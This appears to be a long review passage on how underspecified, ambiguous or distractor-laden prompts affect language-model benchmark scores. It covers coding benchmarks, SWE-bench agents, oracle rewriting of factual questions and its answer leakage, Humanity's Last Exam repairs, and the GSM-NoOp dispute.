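Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, tested how much repetition in a task description matters. They used HumanEval and 1,055 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, whose descriptions are much longer than HumanEval's and usually repeat the same information in the text, the input limits and several worked examples. They had GPT-5-mini remove one explicit requirement from each description and tested ten models.

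On HumanEval, pass@1 fell by an average of 11.8 points, and both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 9.7. On LiveCodeBench, it fell by only 0.9 points on average, though GPT-5-mini lost 4.0. Akli and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments overestimated how fragile coding models are, because those experiments used unusually short descriptions.

One of their examples shows how a careful programmer can recover deleted requirements. The original problem asks for the smallest possible sum of *n* distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to *k*. The rewrite deletes "distinct positive". The programmer can infer "positive" because there would be no smallest sum if negative numbers were allowed. The description also gives 3 as the answer for *n* = 2 and *k* = 6, which must be 1 + 2. This implies that the numbers are distinct, because otherwise 1 + 1 would give a smaller sum.

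A small change in the average score can hide many changes on individual problems. When the researchers removed a requirement from the LiveCodeBench problems, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 69 that it had solved before and solved 54 that it had failed. When they instead kept every requirement but replaced precise words with vaguer ones, it lost 64 problems and gained 52. Because the two sets of figures are so close, much of these changes probably comes from the rewording itself, as with the plain paraphrases that Nahum and colleagues describe.

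Akli and colleagues think some of the gains came from removing details that led a model to recall the wrong solution. In one problem about visiting every city on a road network, a model used the length of the longest road instead of the length of the longest route. It wrote the correct program after the researchers deleted the upper limit on road length. Their explanation is plausible, but they based it on reading the programs afterwards.

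Newer models show the same contrast between short and detailed descriptions. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, July 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on rewritten versions of three benchmarks, including MBPP+ and HumanEval+, which are editions of MBPP and HumanEval with more thorough tests.

| Benchmark and rewrite | Original pass@1 | Pass@1 on rewrites | Fall |
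|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 79.7% | 44.0% | 35.7 points |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 79.7% | 39.1% | 40.6 points |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 79.7% | 12.9% | 66.8 points |
| HumanEval+, underspecified | 92.9% | 87.9% | 5.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 30.8% | 28.5% | 2.3 points |

The HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench rewrites kept examples of inputs and outputs. Nearly all the HumanEval rewrites that Larbi and colleagues print as illustrations drop them, which may explain why their models' scores fell so much more on that benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well wherever the missing information was available elsewhere in the prompt. We would expect a strong model to struggle on all three benchmarks if poor reasoning about unclear language were the main cause of the drops.

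### Whether models notice the problem

Models generally fail to abstain when a question lacks a necessary fact, and coding models tend to write a program regardless of how good the description is. Larbi and colleagues tested whether models could recognize a flawed description by asking each model to label 300 original descriptions and 300 rewrites as clear or unclear.

They scored the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If we call a description "positive" when it is unclear, then $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of unclear and clear descriptions labelled correctly. $FP$ is the number of clear descriptions labelled unclear, and $FN$ the number of unclear ones labelled clear:

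$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

A perfect labeller scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a labeller that is always wrong scores −1. The models scored between −0.1 and 0.47. If clear and unclear descriptions are equally common and the model recognizes both equally well, a score of 0.47 corresponds to about 74% accuracy. The upper figure of 0.55 in Larbi and colleagues' summary comes from a different task, in which GPT-4 had to identify which of the three flaws a rewrite had. When asked what was wrong with a description, the models almost always gave unclear or irrelevant explanations.

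Another way to detect an unclear description is to have a model write several programs and check whether they behave differently. Richter and Papadakis found that this often fails. They had each of three models write ten programs for each rewritten MBPP task. For 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of rewrite, all ten programs behaved identically on the test inputs. For 23% to 55% of the tasks, all ten behaved identically and were wrong, compared with 10% to 16% for the original descriptions.

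Richter and Papadakis treat this as a serious failure, and it is one for users, who get no sign that the program may be wrong. It is weaker evidence of bad reasoning, because a model that can't ask questions does best by always choosing the most probable reading, and a model that does this well would be expected to write the same program ten times. More attempts helped only a little. Given 25 tries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced at least one passing program for 52% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks, compared with 85% of the originals.

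The researchers then let GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, ask questions of a simulated user who knew the intended program. The model's score on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, well below the 75.8% it scored on the original tasks. But the set-up allowed a question only when the model's draft programs behaved differently from one another, so the model could not ask when they all shared the same wrong assumption.

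### Missing details in real software projects

In a short programming exercise, the model has only the prompt to work from, but in a real software project, the existing code may supply what the description leaves out. SWE-bench Verified tests this kind of work with 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Human programmers chose issues with enough detail to solve. An AI agent explores the project, edits the code and runs programs, and hidden tests then check the result.

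For *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace each issue with a short summary too abstract for a coding agent to solve the issue from. Each agent worked in three settings: with the full issue, with only the summary, and with the summary plus up to three exchanges with a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user. It had the full issue and the names of the files to change, and was told to say so if it didn't have the information requested.

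All six models did best with the full issue and worst with the summary alone. Letting them ask questions raised success by up to 74% relative to the summary alone. According to the paper's breakdown of its results, Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 62% of the issues after asking questions. That was 89% of its success rate on full issues, which would put the full rate at about 69%. The paper also gives 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 after asking, which doesn't fit the breakdown. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, solved about 5% after asking, or 54% of its rate on full issues, and fewer than 4.3% from the summaries alone.

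The summaries were supposed to be unsolvable, so the low scores on them are not evidence of fragile reasoning. The full setting also included developers' later discussion of each issue, which makes the gap between the two settings wider than it would be if only the issue had been stripped. More surprisingly, agents solved some of the summarized issues. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code extensively and tried several solutions. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes relied on what it already knew about software standards and happened to guess right. The researchers also suggest that some models may have seen the solutions during training.

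The agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt encouraged them to. Even then, most couldn't tell a full issue from a summary. With the strongest encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 82% of the summaries and only 3% of the full issues, which is an MCC of about 0.8 (the measure Larbi and colleagues used). But the summaries were much shorter than the full issues, so they should have been easy to spot. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions on either.

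### Which omissions hurt most

In a follow-up, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed particular kinds of information from the same 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. They first read programmers' comments on 112 badly described issues and found six kinds of missing information. They then had GPT-5 write three versions of every issue, each omitting one or more of the six, and checked 50 of the versions by hand. On a sample of 700 versions, an agent built on Seed OSS 36B, an open model from ByteDance, solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues.

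To estimate how much each kind of information mattered, they trained a statistical model to predict success from what an issue contained and then computed Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among the things that contributed to it. Let $v(S)$ be the predicted success when an issue contains the set of information $S$. With $n = 6$ kinds of information, the Shapley value of kind $i$ is

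$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the change in predicted success from adding $i$ to what the issue already contains. The formula averages this change over every order in which the six kinds could be added. The researchers then compared the average size of these values across issues.

| Kind of information | Example of what might be missing | Share of total influence |
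|---|---|---|
| Error information | The message showing where the program crashed | 34% |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change | 18% |
| Version or environment | The version of Python | 16% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | The command that triggers the bug | 14% |
| Expected behaviour | The correct output | 11% |
| External references | A link to documentation | 7% |

Error messages probably matter most because they often name the file and line where the problem occurred, which saves the agent a long search. The ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap. The researchers also argue that people most often omit information that matters less, but this claim depends on figures they report inconsistently. Their table shows error information missing from 65% of the badly described issues and expected behaviour missing from 33%, while their text swaps the two.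 If the table is right, people most often omit the information that helps most.

The follow-up also tested giving the agent answers to questions before it starts. The agent solved 22.4% of 250 stripped issues with no questions and 41.6% when given the full issues. With answers to about five questions per issue written by GPT-5, it solved 35.6%. The researchers then trained a small model to ask useful questions that a user could plausibly answer. With answers to about three of these per issue, the agent solved 36.8%, which closed three-quarters of the gap between the stripped and full issues. The agent was the same throughout, so the gain came from the added information. But it still failed on 58.4% of the full issues, so missing information explains only about a quarter of its failures on the stripped ones.

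### Prompts that were unclear as published

These experiments assume that the original descriptions were clear, which isn't always true. Richter and Papadakis list 12 original MBPP tasks that they judged ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. One asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, which is a reasonable interpretation, but it failed because the tests accept only the largest whole number, a requirement missing from the description.

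In *TESTJACK* (October 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues looked for unclear prompts in newer benchmarks, including DeepSWE, which has 113 programming tasks in five languages. DeepSWE's developers wrote the tasks from scratch and designed the tests to accept any program that does what the prompt specifies.

TestJack is mainly a tool for finding faulty programs that pass a benchmark's official tests. An AI agent examines a passing program and writes new tests for requirements that the official ones don't check. TestJack keeps only the new tests that the benchmark's reference solution passes. If a model's program fails one of these tests, either the program is faulty or the prompt didn't make the requirement clear.

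To decide whether the program or the prompt is at fault, Yao and colleagues first check whether the prompt states the requirement. If it does, the program is at fault. If it doesn't, they attribute the failure to the prompt when more than half of the models skip the requirement in most of their passing programs. By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE prompts (26%) were underspecified, as were 3 of 13 prompts from a second benchmark and both prompts from a third.

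One DeepSWE task requires an indicator called "is_following_end" for a window that displays a growing log, but the prompt doesn't define the indicator. It could mean that the user is looking at the end of the log, or that the user is looking at the end and the window is also set to scroll automatically as new lines arrive. These meanings differ only when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution uses the second meaning, but all 30 programs that Yao and colleagues checked use the first.

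The count of 29 is a rough estimate. Most models may skip a clear requirement because they have learned to do only what tests usually check, or they may all misread it in the same way. The audit also examined only a few programs per task in depth, so it could have missed other gaps.

The official tests don't check the disputed behaviour in these 29 prompts, so a program could pass under either interpretation, and the prompts don't show that DeepSWE's published scores are too low. Scores fall when the official tests require something the prompt never mentions, as in the MBPP task about the largest whole number. Yao and colleagues assumed that the benchmarks they audited had no such tests, and did not look for any.

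## Factual questions that were unclear from the start

Many questions in factual benchmarks are unintentionally unclear. Huang and colleagues ran the paired experiment in reverse by finding unclear questions in four existing benchmarks and having a model clarify them. They kept the gold answers the same and measured how much the scores rose. The first version of the paper appeared in February 2026 and the published version in July.

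Natural Questions, one of the four benchmarks, consists of real Google searches with answers taken from Wikipedia. Crowdworkers wrote HotpotQA's questions so that each needs facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Trivia enthusiasts wrote TriviaQA's questions. FRAMES questions chain several facts together, for instance by describing a composer instead of naming him.

### The four steps

The experiment starts with a classifier, a small language model that labels each question "fully specified" or "underspecified" and gives a reason. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then answer the questions, and the researchers compare their scores on the two groups of questions. Next, one of these two models rewrites the underspecified questions and the other answers the rewrites, so neither model answers its own rewrites.

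Oracle rewriting means clarifying a question with the help of its gold answer. The rewriting model receives the original question, the classifier's reason and the gold answer. Its instructions are to keep the core intent, add context, and produce a question that "can be directly answered with the provided short answer without dispute".

The classifier flagged "Who is the richest club in the championship?" because "richest" could refer to income, profit or assets, and "championship" could mean several competitions. Gemini then rewrote the question to ask which English Premier League club had the highest revenue in the latest financial reports. GPT-4o had first answered Leicester City, but after the rewrite it gave the gold answer, Manchester City.

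### How well the classifier finds unclear questions

The classifier is Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. It labelled 71% of questions correctly on the main test set and 77% on a set with expert labels. A model eight times larger did no better, at 70% and 72%.

In the first version of the paper, the classifier flagged 15.9% of TriviaQA and 53.4% of FRAMES. The published version reports a highest share of over 60%. These figures depend heavily on the classifier. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025), the master's thesis that led to the paper, used the same model with different instructions and flagged only 9.8% of TriviaQA, along with 30.0% of Natural Questions and 39.4% of HotpotQA.

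To see how much the errors matter, suppose the classifier labels clear and unclear questions correctly with the same probability $a$. If a share $\pi$ of a benchmark is truly unclear, the share it flags is

$$f = a\pi + (1-a)(1-\pi).$$

With $a = 0.77$, it would flag 23% of a benchmark that had no unclear questions. It flagged only 15.9% of TriviaQA, so its false alarm rate must be lower there than on the expert-labelled set. Its error rates on the other benchmarks may differ too, and estimating them would require people to label a sample from each.

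Some of the classifier's reasons are also false. It flagged a TriviaQA question that asks who composed "The Wedding March" and also calls the piece "Here Comes the Bride". The classifier correctly noted that these names could refer to several pieces, since Mendelssohn wrote the first and Wagner the second. But it also listed a version from a 1935 film of *The Wizard of Oz*, supposedly based on a French melody from 1740. The rewriting model receives these reasons along with the question.

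### Unclear questions and hard questions

In the thesis, Huang compared scores on clear and unclear questions, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The scores below are F1, which here measures how closely an answer's words match those of the gold answer.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, clear | GPT-4o, unclear | Gemini 2.5 Flash, clear | Gemini 2.5 Flash, unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48.2 | 31.4 | 47.3 | 36.0 |
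| HotpotQA | 52.5 | 35.7 | 60.2 | 42.0 |
| TriviaQA | 87.0 | 78.4 | 88.2 | 82.2 |

Both models did worse on the unclear questions in every benchmark, although Gemini's gap on TriviaQA could be due to chance. Often, the gold answer was just one of several good ones. For example, the gold answer to a question about who sang the American anthem at the Super Bowl is Pink, but GPT-4o named Chris Stapleton, who sang it in a different year. Huang found that a substantial share of the mismatches came from questions with a missing date.

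But the two groups contain different questions, and the unclear ones may be harder for other reasons. The classifier sometimes flagged a question because it didn't recognize a name. It treated "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair" as an unclear reference, although GPT-4o correctly named Stephen Foster as the song's writer. Huang argues that such mistakes can only raise the unclear group's scores, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. That holds when the larger model answers correctly. On average, though, names that a small model doesn't recognize are probably more obscure, and larger models will get more of those questions wrong too, so the mistakes could instead widen the measured gap.

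Other flagged questions have faults unrelated to clarity. One HotpotQA question asks who created a superheroine manga that ran from 1994 to 1995. Both models answered Naoko Takeuchi, the creator of *Sailor Moon*, but that manga began in 1991. The gold answer is "Tonde Burin", the title of a manga rather than a person's name, so the correct answer would also have been marked wrong.

### How much the scores rose

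Huang and colleagues then compared each flagged question with its rewrite. They scored the answers by F1 and by "answer accuracy", in which a language model judges how well an answer agrees with the gold answer.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, answer accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash, F1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 58.0 → 73.4 | 38.8 → 50.0 | 54.9 → 68.1 |
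| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 42.2 → 61.3 | 41.2 → 50.6 | 45.3 → 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 84.3 → 92.8 | 76.0 → 74.4 | 84.3 → 87.6 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 27.2 → 51.5 | 37.1 → 46.5 | 42.0 → 54.6 |

Answer accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, by 3.3 to 24.3 points. F1 also rose in every comparison except Gemini on TriviaQA, where it fell by 1.6 points even though answer accuracy rose by 3.3. Gemini may have worded correct answers differently from the gold answers, which lowers F1. TriviaQA also left the least room for improvement, since both models already scored 84.3 on its flagged questions.

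Huang and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures come from underspecified questions rather than the models' limitations. Even with help from the gold answer, rewriting the questions recovered only part of the missing score. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o was 42 points short of full marks before rewriting and gained 15.4, or 37% of the shortfall. Across all eight comparisons, the share recovered ranged from 21% to 54%. Wrong gold answers or rewrites that are still unclear may explain some of the remaining shortfall, but some of it is probably due to the models.

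### What the rewrites gave away

A person who clarifies a question tells the listener which reading they meant. If a model has seen the gold answer before rewriting a question, its rewrite can also reveal something about the answer, as happens in some of the published examples.

| Subject of the original question | First answer | Gold answer | What the rewrite adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the majority of US debt | The US government | Japan and China | Asks for the top two foreign countries |
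| The umbrella term for Rutgers and many Ivy League schools | "Elite schools" and similar | Colonial colleges | Says the schools date from the colonial period |
| The second month of the Roman calendar | February | April | Says that March came first |
| The king of Siam during the sixth-deadliest single-day terrorist attack in US history | There was no king of Siam | Prajadhipok | Names the attack and gives its date in 1927 |

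The Rutgers rewrite contains the word "colonial", which is half the answer. The calendar rewrite is a fair clarification, because the Romans used different calendars at different times, but it also makes the question very easy. The debt rewrite changes the question to fit a gold answer that was wrong for the original wording, since Japan and China don't own a majority of US debt.

The question about Siam was more difficult than unclear, because a reader had to find the attack, work out its date and then look up the king. GPT-4o replied that Siam had already become Thailand, so it had apparently picked a much later attack. The rewrite supplies the attack and the date, leaving only the king to look up. Another FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. Its rewrite names the composer, Franz Liszt,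 and the disease, typhoid fever. Questions like these may help explain why the classifier flagged so much of FRAMES and why GPT-4o gained most there.

We can state the difference between clarifying and leaking more exactly. Let $q$ be the original question, $r$ the intended reading, $a$ the gold answer and $q'$ the rewrite. A fair rewriter satisfies

$$P(q' \mid q, r, a) = P(q' \mid q, r).$$

The test is whether a rewriter given the intended reading would word the question the same way whether or not it had seen the answer. The Rutgers rewrite almost certainly fails. The football rewrite is harder to judge. "Premier League" identifies a reading, but the rewriter probably chose it over the second-tier Championship only because the gold answer was Manchester City.

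Huang and colleagues measured the word overlap between each question and its gold answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On Natural Questions, the overlap rose from 0.049 to 0.077 in one set of rewrites and to 0.107 in the other. It rose significantly in seven of the eight sets of rewrites. The exception was a HotpotQA set, where it barely changed even though the answering model gained at least 15 points in accuracy. So copying words from the answer can't explain all the gains. But this measure misses hints such as "March came first", which shares no word with the answer "April".

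When run on the rewritten questions, the original classifier judged most of them fully specified. The paper's table gives shares from 72% to 86%, but its caption puts the lowest at 64%. Gemini's figure is 83.6% on three benchmarks, so one entry may be a copying error. The check also doesn't detect leakage, because a question can be clear and still give away its answer.

### The missing control and the upper bound

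The rewriting results cover only the questions flagged as unclear. A useful control would be to rewrite clear questions in the same way, also using their gold answers. Subtracting the gain on clear questions from the gain on unclear ones would give a rough estimate of how much clarification itself contributed. GPT-4o gained 15.4 points on the unclear questions from Natural Questions. If it also gained 10 points on the clear ones, only about 5 points could be attributed to clarification. Clear questions usually start with higher scores and so have less room to improve, so researchers would need to match the two groups by initial score.

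Another control would be to give the rewriter a different plausible answer, which would help separate questions that have several readings from those that are just difficult. The rewriter could easily produce a natural version of the calendar question whose answer is February, by saying that January came first, but it could not do the same for the vaccine question without changing the facts.

Huang and colleagues describe their rewriting experiment as an "upper-bound analysis". The gains show roughly how much clarification could help if the rewriter always knew what the questioner wanted. The description is sensible, but it weakens their conclusion about the cause of the failures. Because the gold answer was available for the rewriting, clarity alone could have contributed much less than the full 24-point gain. In ordinary use, no one has the gold answer, so a system would have to ask the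 user or guess.

### Clarifying Humanity's Last Exam

In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) tried to clarify questions using background text from which a model had removed the answer. Their main example is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. They used a subset of its chemistry and biology questions that the research organization FutureHouse had checked against published literature.

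For each question, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b edited the supporting text to remove anything that gave away the answer. Another model then used the edited text to rewrite the question, filling in background and stating hidden assumptions. The model under test saw only the rewritten question. When gpt-oss-20b rewrote the questions, accuracy rose from 13.9% to 37.2% for GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model from August 2025. Across 19 models and 15 datasets, rewriting raised accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points.

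The background text did not contain the answers, but the rewriter's prompt included the correct answer along with the question and the text, so this is also oracle rewriting. Majurski and Matuszek nevertheless argue that the rewritten question can be fairly compared with the original question plus background text, because the rewriting uses only answer-free text.

One of their examples comes from a reading test called SQuAD. The original question was what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals, and the rewrite was which portion of the electromagnetic spectrum such lasers generally operate in. The edited background text describes the crystals only as "used in lasers" and doesn't mention the spectrum. "What kind" could also have meant the laser's power or design, so the rewriter most likely chose the spectrum because it had seen the answer. The rewrite rules out every other type of answer,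 though it doesn't reveal which part of the spectrum is correct.

The researchers told the rewriter not to include the answer or anything that would give it away. They also had gpt-oss-120b score, from 1 to 10, how much each question gave away its answer, and discarded any rewrite that scored higher than the original. This should catch a rewrite like the one containing "colonial". It may miss a hint that narrows ten possible answers to two, because the score depends on whether the question contains the information needed to answer it. Majurski and Matuszek say the filter leaves a benchmark that is "strictly more difficult", which is hard to reconcile with such large gains in accuracy.

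Two further tests suggest that clearer wording wasn't the main cause of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. In the first, models answered the original questions with the answer-free background text placed in front. Rewriting the questions had no consistent advantage over this on Humanity's Last Exam, although it was 13.5 points better on average across all the datasets. Much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam may therefore have come from the added information rather than the new wording.

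In the second test, the answering model received the background text and had to rewrite the question before answering it in the same response, and the gains disappeared. Majurski and Matuszek think that rewriting and answering compete for the model's attention when it does both at once. A simpler explanation is that the model no longer had help from a rewriter that had been given the correct answer. Separating the steps may still matter, since DisambiguSLM improved scores with a separate clarifying step and no correct answer provided. The researchers could check this by repeating their main experiment with the correct answer removed from the rewriter's prompt.

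### When experts repair the questions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts correct Humanity's Last Exam directly. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain. For each repair, two independent teams each proposed a version, and another group of experts chose between the versions or combined them, making as few changes as they could.

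Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected benchmark. On items where the original question or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. This is good evidence that faults in the benchmark had lowered scores, but it doesn't show how much unclear wording contributed, because Zhai and colleagues corrected gold answers as well as questions. They also used models' answers to help find suspicious items and suggest repairs, which may have favoured corrections that the models already agreed with.

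Wrong answers and unclear questions can be hard to tell apart. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles it can survive. The question doesn't give the maximum number of cycles needed to solve it. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model can do the whole calculation correctly and still be marked wrong. Stating the number of cycles would be an easy and fair clarification, because the model would still have to do all the physics.

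## Arithmetic problems with an added remark, and the dispute over them

The experiments so far made questions less clear by removing or blurring information. Researchers can also add a distractor, a statement meant to have no bearing on the answer. A solver that understands the problem should ignore it, while one that only recognizes familiar types of problem may try to use it. *A Meaning-based Statistical English Math Word Problem Solver* (2018) added irrelevant quantities to 136 word problems that two programs predating today's chatbots could solve. For example, a problem about Tim's flowers might gain a number belonging to Mary.

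The best-known test of this kind comes from Apple's *GSM-Symbolic*, in which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that one added remark cut GPT-4o's accuracy on school arithmetic from 94.9% to 63.1%. They concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. The paper first appeared in October 2024, and people still cite it against current models. In March 2026, other researchers repeated the test and found that the drop in accuracy almost disappeared once they removed every remark that might reasonably change the answer.

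### Changed names and numbers

Apple's experiment started from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic operations. Models may have seen these problems in training, so Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. In one template, someone has blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings, then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the number of toys to a given total. In every version, the number of balls is the total minus the other three quantities.

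Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions, called GSM-Symbolic. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Gemma scored 88.6% when only the names changed, so its drop seems to come more from the new numbers than from the new names.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked whether these falls were larger than chance would produce. They reran 20 of the open models. The 50 versions of a problem are not independent, because a model that can't handle the bouncy-ball problem will probably fail most of them. So they let each problem have its own difficulty:

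$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_{ij} + u_i.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model solves version $j$ of problem $i$, $u_i$ reflects how easy that problem is, and $V_{ij}$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original. The effect of changing the names and numbers is $\beta_1$, which was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. Testing 20 models makes a false positive more likely, and after a correction for this, only Microsoft's Phi-2 still showed a significant effect.

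Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up $\log_{10} n$ for every whole number $n$ in a problem, which roughly tracks the total number of digits. After they accounted for this, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Those models may have struggled with harder arithmetic rather than the reasoning.

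Scores may have fallen even where the difference wasn't statistically significant, because a drop of a few points is hard to detect with only 100 original problems. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so their agreement could partly be because those problems use smaller numbers.

None of this applies to the added remarks, which Długosz and colleagues left out of their analysis. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.1 points when the names and numbers changed, and by another 31.8 points when a remark was added.

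### The remark that should change nothing

For the second test, Mirzadeh and colleagues took the templates and added a statement that looks relevant but shouldn't affect the calculation. They called the result GSM-NoOp, with "NoOp" short for "no operation". In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

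The added remark doesn't change the gold answer, so these problems are fixed-answer rewrites. The table compares scores on them with scores on GSM-Symbolic for some of the models, all from 2024.

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Absolute fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 points | 17% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 points | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 points | 34% |
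| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 points | 41% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 points | 66% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 points | 78% |

The paper's often-quoted fall of "up to 65%" is in percentage points and starts from GSM8K itself, where Phi-3-mini scored 83.7%.

Some of the scores for small open models look unreliable. The paper gives Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version (further trained to follow requests) identical scores on both GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp, even though their GSM8K scores are 20 points apart. Długosz and colleagues ran both models on GSM-Symbolic and got 47.4% for the original and 69.9% for the tuned version. A copying error seems likely. The OpenAI models' scores are not duplicated this way.

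### The argument for pattern matching

The kind of mistakes the models made supports Mirzadeh and colleagues' case better than the size of the fall in accuracy does. The models could do the arithmetic (Gemma 2 9B got 98% of the individual calculations right in its GSM-Symbolic answers), and they could usually solve the same kind of problem without the remark. In their mistakes, the models turned a number in the remark into an extra operation. They often treated any mention of a discount as a multiplication, whatever the context. The researchers suggest that training data mostly contained problems in which every piece of information was needed. A program that had learned which phrases go with which operations, without learning why, would make these mistakes.

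One published example is hard to excuse. Liam buys school supplies at prices the problem describes as current, and the question is what he should pay now if prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is

$$24 \times 6.75 + 10 \times 11 + 19 = 291 \text{ dollars}.$$

The strongest model tested, o1-preview, worked out last year's prices and answered $261.90. No sensible reading of "now" leads there.

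The researchers also tried to teach the models to ignore the remarks. They replaced the eight solved examples in their standard prompt with eight from GSM-NoOp, each solved without using the remark. Llama 3 8B's score barely changed, from 18.6% to 19.2%, and Phi-3-medium's fell from 29.4% to 22.6%. If the models had used the remarks only because they assumed the questioner wanted them to, these examples should have helped. This result is the paper's best evidence for fragile reasoning, but the test covered only four small models and neither GPT-4o nor o1-preview.

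A related experiment is harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. The eight examples in the prompt were solved versions of the same problem without the remark, so copying their steps with the new numbers would give the right answer. Gemma 2B's score on GSM-NoOp rose from 4.7% to 48.3% and Mistral 7B's from 16.2% to 62.5%. Both scores were well above what the models had achieved on GSM-Symbolic with ordinary examples, so they were probably copying. Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-medium, which were much better at ordinary problems, gained about a point each. Pattern matching would have helped them here, so they seem to have been responding to the remark.

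People usually mention things because they matter, and some of the added remarks are worded as if they affect the answer. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. Donating bread doesn't change what it cost, so the gold answer is $60. Both o1 models answered $39, the difference for the items kept. Because of the "if", a reader could sensibly take the donation as part of the question. Apple never released the GSM-NoOp problems, so it is unknown how many are like this.

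### Repeating the test in 2026

The researchers who repeated the test in March 2026 therefore had to make their own distractors. They took ten versions of each of Apple's 100 templates and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 add a remark containing a number to each problem, guided by the examples in Apple's paper. This gave 945 usable problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then labelled each remark as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It judged only 117 (12.4%) truly irrelevant, even though the researchers had told Claude to avoid ambiguous remarks.

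One remark that passed says that a store gives 15% off orders of 50 or more anchors. If the problem were about 20 anchors at $10 each, the discount wouldn't apply and the total would still be $200. One remark that failed says that three of Qasim's baskets in a basketball game "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". If the problem originally gave him ten 3-point baskets, this would lower his total from 30 points to 27.

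| Remark | Answer if it changes nothing | Answer if it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Discount on 50 or more anchors | 20 × 10 = $200 | 200 × 0.85 = $170 |
| Three baskets downgraded | 10 × 3 = 30 points | 7 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 27 points |

The only correct answer to the anchor problem is $200, because the order is too small to qualify for the discount. The basketball problem has two defensible answers. Qasim scored 30 points if the ten baskets were counted after the review, and 27 if they were counted before it. The word "later" favours 27, but the gold answer is 30, the score without the remark.

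The researchers tested the 2024 version of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the full set of distractors, the models' scores fell almost as much as in Apple's paper. On the 117 that passed the audit, the models lost 0 to 2 points, and none of these losses was statistically distinguishable from zero. The use of newer models doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-4o also lost almost nothing on the audited set. The researchers conclude that the models had reasonably judged that the extra information might matter.

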